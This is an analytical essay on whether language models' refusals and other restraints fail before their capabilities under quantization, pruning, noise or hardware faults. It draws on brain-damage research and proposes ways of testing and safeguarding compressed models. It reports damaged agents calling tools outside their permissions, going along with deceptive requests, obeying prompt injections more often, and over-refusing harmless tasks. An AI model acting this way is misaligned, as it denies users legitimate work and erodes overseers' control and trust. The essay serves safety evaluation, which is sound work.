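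Learning order matters partly because it affects margins, the distance between a network's output and the threshold for an error. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a small network on patterns that followed a rule and patterns that did not. The network saw some of each kind 20 times as often as the rest. It learned frequent and regular patterns first, and these ended up with the largest margins. It also lost them last, whether the damage was noise, shrunken weights or deleted connections.

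Refusal examples are rare in training, which should narrow the margin. But they are also very regular, since thousands of different requests call for nearly the same opening, and this should widen it. Bullinaria found that these two influences can nearly cancel. When irregular patterns appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, light damage mostly removed the regular patterns and heavy damage mostly removed the irregular ones. Knowing that refusal is learned late is therefore not enough to predict whether it will fail first.

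### Where the damage falls

Refusal may also depend on relatively few parts of a network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that about 50 attention heads, the units that draw information from earlier words, control safety in Llama models. It also cites a finding that 5% of neurons can account for more than 90% of the causal effect on safety.

Random damage isn't necessarily worse for a small set of components than for a large one. Suppose an accident disables each component with a probability of 20%. A function that relies on 50 equally important components loses 20% of them on average, and so does one that relies on 5,000. But the standard deviation of that loss is about 5.7 percentage points for the first function and 0.6 for the second, so luck matters more when a function relies on fewer components. This may partly explain why Badkur and Dak found that refusal varied much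 more than capabilities between copies with the same amount of noise. It can't be the main explanation if their noise reached every component at once.

Where a function is located in the model matters much more when damage is concentrated in one place. The best evidence that location can determine the order of failure comes from Azizi and colleagues' looped models, in which the order changed when safety training acted on randomly chosen passes instead of the last one.

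Functions that rely on mostly the same parts of a model should decline together. Elluru and colleagues' results with LLaVA are consistent with this. The model's refusals fell by about the same amount whether they pruned the components that seemed most important to safety or a random selection.

Refusal may also work differently in different model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that refusal in some families depends on a small, separable signal of harm and uses little of what the model represents about right and wrong. In GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, an argument can turn a refusal into compliance or compliance into a refusal. If refusal in GPT-OSS depends on a chain of reasoning, damage may affect it more like it affects performance on a long task.

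Larger models have more spare capacity. In Bullinaria's network with 30 hidden units, a single connection could contribute more to an output than the net total, because contributions of opposite sign partly cancelled. Losing that connection could change the answer completely. With 100 hidden units, such dominant connections were rare. Small networks also produced orders of failure that disappeared in larger ones. Some of the odd results from language models with 1 or 2 billion weights could have a similar cause, although even these models are vastly larger than Bullinaria's networks.

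Orgad and colleagues separated the ability to write harmful answers from ordinary abilities most cleanly in their larger models. So although a large model may withstand scattered damage better than a small one, it may still lose one function and keep the others if the damage hits particular weights.

### What a dissociation shows

When one function fails and another survives, both may still depend on the same machinery, because the failed function may have been harder. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both activities need the knee, but running puts more strain on it.

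The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice described this problem in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains that his example was a patient who could read common words but not rare ones. Shallice called such a result a *resource artefact*, because a shortage of one shared resource can produce it. Nobody would conclude from this example that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words.

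The same caution applies when refusal outlasts mathematics. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that switching off neurons important for reasoning hurt performance on a reasoning task but hardly affected a safety task, and concludes that refusal does not rely on deep reasoning. But the safety task was much easier, which could explain why its score stayed high. Before the damage, accuracy on it was nearly 100% at every layer, while accuracy on the reasoning task rose above 60% only in the later layers.

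A double dissociation is stronger evidence because the task that is easier for one patient is harder for another. A patient known as HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. Another, KF, could not reliably repeat two digits but formed long-term memories normally. KF's case was hard to reconcile with psychologists' earlier view that new memories had to pass through short-term storage.

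Shallice showed that even two opposite patterns can be misleading. In the table of margins, a copy with a shift of 1 keeps 69% of its narrow refusals and 97% of its long tasks, so restraint seems weaker. A copy with a shift of 2 keeps 60% of the refusals and 25% of the tasks, so capability seems weaker. But the second copy is worse at both, and more of the same damage explains both patterns. Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each task, and to require that one do better on the first task and worse on the second.

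EVR and a typical Alzheimer's patient show a double dissociation, since EVR had the better memory and the Alzheimer's patient has the sounder conduct. The models from which Orgad and colleagues deleted different sets of weights also show one. So do the two noisy Llama 2 outputs that Peng and colleagues published, but with one prompt for each function, that could be chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism. They attribute them to the tails of a bell curve, since randomly damaging enough copies of a network is likely to produce a few with strikingly opposite impairments.

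Even a reliable double dissociation does not necessarily mean that each function has its own part of the network. The psychologist David Plaut showed this in 1995 with a network that linked the spelling of 40 words to their meaning and sound. One patient had correctly read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another had read 13% and 67%. Plaut reproduced both patterns by damaging different connections, although the network had no separate part for either kind of word. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning and relied more on connections within the network's store of meanings, while abstract words relied more on the connections leading in from spelling.

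Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network, using 100 damaged copies. When they deleted random connections between spelling and meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Deleting connections within the store of meanings almost always hurt concrete words more. By the same reasoning, Orgad and colleagues' result shows that a language model's refusal and harmful ability depend on the weights in different ways, but not that either occupies a separate part of the model.

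### How far the comparison with brains goes

Brain damage shows how such evidence can mislead, but it is a poor guide to which function a language model will lose first, partly because the restraints hold back different things. A patient with frontotemporal dementia may act on hunger, anger or sexual desire, which arise without anyone asking. A chat model's refusal holds back a likely continuation of text, and losing it has no effect until someone makes a request.

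The idea that damage releases an older behaviour also fits language models only partly. Post-training teaches a model both to refuse requests and to answer them helpfully, so damage that removed everything learned late would also remove much of the helpfulness. The model would then be closer to a base model, which continues text unpredictably and sometimes refuses.

In both brains and language models, a function can depend more on some parts than on others, so the effect of damage depends on where it occurs. Neurologists can link inhibition to particular frontal and temporal regions across many patients, but the parts that matter for refusal vary between models and training methods. No part of a language model corresponds to the frontal lobes closely enough for us to predict the effects of damage from a patient's symptoms.

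The kinds of damage also differ. Rounding and random noise affect the whole network, whereas frontotemporal dementia and surgery affect particular brain regions. Bullinaria suggests using noise or shrunken weights to imitate diffuse diseases such as Alzheimer's, and deleting neighbouring units to imitate a stroke. Diffuse damage matches Alzheimer's only loosely, because the disease usually does its earliest serious damage around the hippocampus. Alcohol and sleep loss are closer to whole-network damage, and neither clearly supports the idea that inhibition fails first.

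The comparison is most useful for understanding recovery. Patients often improve after an injury as the brain adjusts, although those with dementia get worse. A damaged model stays as it is until someone retrains it. In both cases, relearning can change the order of losses that an observer sees. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words and found only a small difference between the kinds of words it lost, but retraining turned this into a strong dissociation. Similarly, Dhoka and colleagues retrained a pruned Qwen model without safety examples. It regained much of its function calling but still refused far fewer unsafe prompts than before pruning. Pruning had destroyed the skill and retraining had brought much of it back, but an observer who tested only the retrained model might conclude that pruning had removed restraint and spared skill.

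## What the order means for risk

When restraint fails before a capability, the danger depends on how wide a range of damage leaves the capability without the restraint, how many copies of the model fall within that range, and what those copies can still do. A narrow range that includes a popular compressed version of the model could cause much more harm than a wide range that includes no version anyone runs.

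### Two models that stop refusing together

Suppose damage runs from 0 to 1, and two invented models both stop refusing harmful requests at 0.3 and lose the ability to recall facts at 0.7. Model A can use software tools until 0.6, but model B only until 0.2. People run 10,000 copies of each model. In both cases, 200 copies have damage between 0.3 and 0.6, 20 between 0.6 and 0.7, and the rest below 0.3.

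The expected harm is a sum over all the copies of

harmful requests received × share carried out × harm done each time

Suppose each copy receives one harmful question and one harmful tool task a year. Answering the question does 1 unit of harm, and completing the task does 50. The models refuse all harmful requests below a damage level of 0.3, and above it they carry out any they are still capable of.

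| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uninhibited range for recalling facts | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Uninhibited range for using tools | 0.3 to 0.6 | none |
| Copies that answer harmful questions | 220 | 220 |
| Copies that carry out harmful tool tasks | 200 | 0 |
| Harm per year | 220 + (200 × 50) = 10,220 | 220 |

The two models would score the same on a refusal test at every level of damage, yet model A does 46 times as much harm. Model B's owner also gets a warning, because the model's tools stop working before its refusals do.

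If everyone running model A switched to milder compression that kept damage below 0.3, the harm would fall to zero, although the range would stay the same width. Real damage also clusters at a few levels, because people tend to download one of a few standard formats. Whether a popular format falls inside the range can therefore matter more than the range's width.

### Where models get damaged

Compression is the most common source of damage. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In a sample covering about half of all downloads, quantized models' share rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. The sample includes image and audio models, so the share for language models may be quite different. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do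 Not*, writes that small open models are "almost never deployed at full precision" and usually run on ordinary hardware at 3 or 4 bits. He offers this as background and did not measure it.

The people who compress a model are often not the people who trained it. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A developer may therefore test its model's refusals carefully but have no control over the version many people use.

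Companies that run models for customers also reduce precision to save money. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarizes a study by Kurtic and colleagues, who ran more than 500,000 evaluations of compressed Llama 3.1 models. Models in an 8-bit format lost no measurable accuracy, and those with 4-bit weights often did about as well as those with 8-bit weights. The evaluations measured accuracy and writing quality, but not whether compression changed how often the models refused requests.

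A provider can also round the *KV cache*, a store of intermediate results for the text the model has already processed, without changing the weights. Xu (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. No single precision was safe for all eleven models.

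Faulty hardware can damage any model, compressed or not. Meta (2025) reports that about one device in a thousand is affected by silent data corruption, in which a chip miscalculates without leaving a detectable trace. At that rate, a provider with 50,000 chips would have about 50 faulty ones, each serving many users. Meta warns that the resulting errors can bypass privacy and integrity policies. Many individual errors are trivial, though. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found that flipping the low-order bits of a number, which barely changes its value, did almost no harm.

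At least one developer tests the compressed versions it releases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a 16-bit model with its 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The 16-bit model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the 8-bit version 89.7% and the 4-bit version 88.5%. All three answered about 82% of harmless requests, so the compressed versions did not keep their refusal rates by becoming more cautious in general.

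### Failures that quality checks miss

The strongest reason for concern is that nobody may notice when a model loses its restraints. A model that has stopped refusing still answers harmless requests well, so ordinary users have no reason to complain. The nine hidden-danger versions that Kadadekar found would have passed a check that measured only quality.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in medicine. When quantized to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one medical exam better than any other model in the study, but it also had the largest safety loss, as its refusals fell by 17.8%. The exam therefore can't replace a safety test, although one mismatch among a handful of models doesn't establish that accuracy and safety are unrelated.

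Quality checks can miss failures of ability too. In *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) gave compressed models two written procedures and asked for the exact steps of one. They compressed Mistral 7B with *low-rank truncation*, which replaces each large table of weights with a simpler approximation. The model's perplexity rose by 7%, within what they call the usual limit of 15%, but it added an average of 1.7 steps from outside the procedure to each answer. Pruning raised perplexity by 18% but led to no added steps. The extra steps came from other procedures in the test, so the model was probably confusing instructions rather than ignoring a restraint. The errors would still be a problem for a company that let the model carry out the procedure.

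### Why the danger may be limited

Mild compression often changes very little. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) includes a test of Gemma 7B on harmful requests in English. The original model gave unsafe answers to 6.9% of them, compared with 6.2% under AWQ, 6.1% under GPTQ and 7.3% in an 8-bit format. The SmoothQuant version gave no unsafe answers, but only because 99.8% of its output was invalid.

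Heavy damage tends to ruin the long tasks that serious harm would require. Prejzner tested three models on 67 tasks that involved calling weather tools, many of which took several steps. The best model completed 81% of the tasks at 8 bits, 72% at 3 bits and 4% at 2 bits. The other two also collapsed between 3 and 2 bits. A model at 2 bits may have lost its restraint, but it would be of little use for harm that takes many steps. When Dhoka and colleagues removed layers from small models, tool use also failed, and it did so before refusal.

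This protection has limits. Prejzner's best model still completed most tasks at 3 bits, so if a restraint failed at that point, the agent would remain capable. Some harms also take only one step, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

Refusal tests can also exaggerate the danger, because much of the material they cover is available elsewhere. Someone who wants a basic tutorial on computer viruses can search for one, and SORRY-Bench, a widely used set of unsafe requests, includes a request for the meanest possible insult. A model that answers these adds little to what a person could already do. The argument is weaker for an *agent*, a model that acts through software tools, because an agent may be able to transfer money from an employer's account, while a search engine can only explain how to make a transfer.

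### Restraints on what an agent does

An agent needs restraints that a refusal test does not cover, such as not deceiving people, not exceeding its permissions and stopping when told to. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models that follow every rule in text-only tests may break rules once they have tools.

A suitable model to damage is hard to find, because it must start with both restraint and the ability to complete harmful tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm test when they had tools but no added safety instructions, so they had no restraint to lose in that setting. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) notes that small models often complete almost no harmful tasks because they lack the ability, which a careless reader could mistake for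 safety.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on deception. The researchers compressed Qwen3-4B, gave each version 300 prompts from each of four tests, and used another language model to judge the responses.

| Share of prompts on which Qwen3-4B | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits, AWQ | 4 bits, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| went along with a deceptive request | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
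| fulfilled an unsafe request | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| followed explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| handled an ordinary user's request | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

In the INT4 version, the model's resistance to deceptive requests fell from 57.3% to 46.3%, so it kept 81% of its original resistance. It kept 87% of its success on ordinary requests and 99% on explicit instructions. Restraint therefore failed first, though only narrowly if capability is measured by ordinary requests. With 300 prompts, the 11-point rise in deception is unlikely to be chance, but the 4-point rise in unsafe answers could be. The test is close to an ordinary refusal test because it measures whether a model will deceive when asked. It doesn't measure whether an agent will mislead its own user without being asked.

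*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents exceed their permission. In its tests, an agent helped a simulated customer with a phone problem, and each had their own tools. At 16 bits, 19.5% of the calls made by one model, Gemma-4-31B, were to tools outside its own list, nearly always the customer's. At 4 bits, 38.3% were. Its score for solving the customer's problem fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%.

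The score stayed flat because the test allowed ten failed calls per conversation, and the agent usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues counted only conversations with two failed calls or fewer, the gap between the original and compressed models grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. Compression mostly made existing errors more frequent, which is what we would expect if the original had been choosing the right tool by a narrow margin. Only 0.18% of the compressed model's out-of-list calls named a tool that the original had never tried.

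Jang and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, and the model may simply have lost track of which tools belonged to whom. Training may never have taught it to hold back. The result was also unusual, since only one other of the ten combinations of model and task showed a clear increase, from 0.26% to 1.21%. Compression to 8 bits had no clear effect on such calls in any combination.

One of Prejzner's tests checked for unauthorized actions. Two of the models passed it at 3 bits and failed it at 2 bits, where their tool use also collapsed. This is only weak evidence that restraint and capability failed together, because each model was tested on a single task.

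Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied hardware faults in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* They ran agents more than 4,300 times, each time with two flipped bits in one randomly chosen weight. They measured how often agents obeyed *prompt injections*, instructions that an outsider hides in the material an agent reads. Among runs in which the agent still did its job correctly, the rate changed by less than 2 percentage points in all three models. In a separate set of scenarios, harmful actions rose from 33% to 42% of runs in one model and fell slightly in the other two. The researchers caution that more rigorous statistics are needed to tell such changes from ordinary variation.

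An average can hide a rare but serious fault. Rubey and colleagues picked one fault that had led to a successful injection and repeated the whole test with it. The agent's success at its proper tasks went from 56% to 58%, but the rate at which it obeyed injections rose from 31% to 43%. In tasks set in a workplace chat program, that rate rose from 57% to 92%. Because they chose a fault that had already led to a successful injection, the result shows what one bad weight can do but doesn't show how often that happens.

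None of these experiments tested whether a damaged agent stops when told to. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into an ordinary agent task already under way. A tester could give the same interrupted tasks to a model and its compressed copy and compare how often each stops.

### Testing the version that people run

The simplest response is to test the compressed model itself, which requires no assumption about what fails first. Li and colleagues argue that developers should recheck a model's safety after compression instead of assuming that compression preserved it. The clinical study recommends "task-specific and model-specific quantization safety audits as standard practice". These recommendations are not binding.

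Tests have to match how people will run the model. Xu's results mean that a safe model can become less safe, with the same weights, when a provider rounds the cache. Changing the system prompt can also alter refusal. The tests also need to include harmless requests to catch over-refusal.

Cost is the main obstacle. Kadadekar's six models came in 45 compressed versions, and each would need its own tests. Those tests would also have to be large. Suppose two versions both truly refuse 90% of harmful requests and their answers vary independently. With 100 requests each, chance alone would separate their scores by 5 points or more about a quarter of the time, but with 1,000 each it would almost never do so. Cheap screens such as Kadadekar's can help choose which versions to test fully, but a volunteer who repackages models may still lack both the money for full tests and the original developer's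 test set.

Testing before release also can't catch hardware faults, which appear later and differ from one machine to the next. Meta checks its machines repeatedly while they are in service. One of its tools checks the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and a faster one takes only days.

### Safeguards that do not share the damage

A safeguard outside the model is most useful if restraint fails before capabilities, because it can block harmful actions that the model can still carry out but no longer refuses. It might be a permission system that blocks certain actions, or a separate filter that checks requests and answers.

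A safeguard such as a filter works best when its failures are unrelated to the model's. Suppose a damaged model complies with 20% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 2% of harmful requests get through. If the filter is another language model compressed in the same way, or runs on the same faulty chip, both may fail on the same requests, and as many as 10% could get through.

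Simple rules in ordinary software avoid much of this problem. In the phone-support test, the software rejected calls to tools outside the agent's list, no matter how often the compressed model made them. But a rule covers only what its author thought to forbid. An agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful email. And someone who runs a downloaded model at home may not install any safeguards at all.

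External guardrails can also hide the damage to a model. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance* warns that they can suppress visible harm while an agent keeps trying to break the rules. Operators therefore need to record blocked attempts as well as completed actions. A sudden rise in blocked attempts after compression would be a sign that the model had changed, even if no harm had occurred.

Safeguards can block useful work too. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* added safety instructions and an explicit refusal tool to GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both then refused more than 90% of harmful tasks, but GPT-4o also refused 19% of harmless ones and GPT-5 refused 24%. If one task in a thousand is harmful, GPT-4o would refuse about 190 harmless tasks for each harmful one it refused. Damage to the model could also affect this safeguard, because the model decides when to use the refusal tool.

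### Making restraint and capability fail together

Developers could also try to train models so that restraint never fails before the capabilities it is meant to control. This would work only if training can change which fails first, as it apparently did in Azizi and colleagues' looped models.

One way to close the gap is to make the dangerous capability more fragile. If model A lost its tools at damage 0.3 instead of 0.6, its yearly harm would drop from 10,220 to 220. But the 200 copies with damage between 0.3 and 0.6 would also lose their tools for harmless work, and their owners would probably switch to another model.

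Making refusal last longer avoids that drawback. If model A kept refusing until 0.6, only 20 copies could do harm, and they could only answer questions, for a total of 20 units. However, raising the score of the refusal word on every request would protect refusals with narrow margins but also make the model refuse some harmless requests it used to answer. The training has to widen the margin on harmful requests without changing how the model responds to the rest.

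Training that makes a model more tolerant of damage in general could widen the uninhibited range but still reduce harm. Suppose it doubled all of model A's limits. The model would stop refusing at 0.6 and still be able to use its tools at any damage on the scale, so the uninhibited range would be wider. But only 20 copies would fall inside it, and the harm would be 20 × 51 = 1,020 units, a tenth of the original figure.

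Later training could undo any of these arrangements. Retraining a pruned model without safety examples can restore its skills but leave refusal weak. A developer who links restraint to capability would need the link to survive retraining by others, or would have to persuade them to include refusals in the training data.
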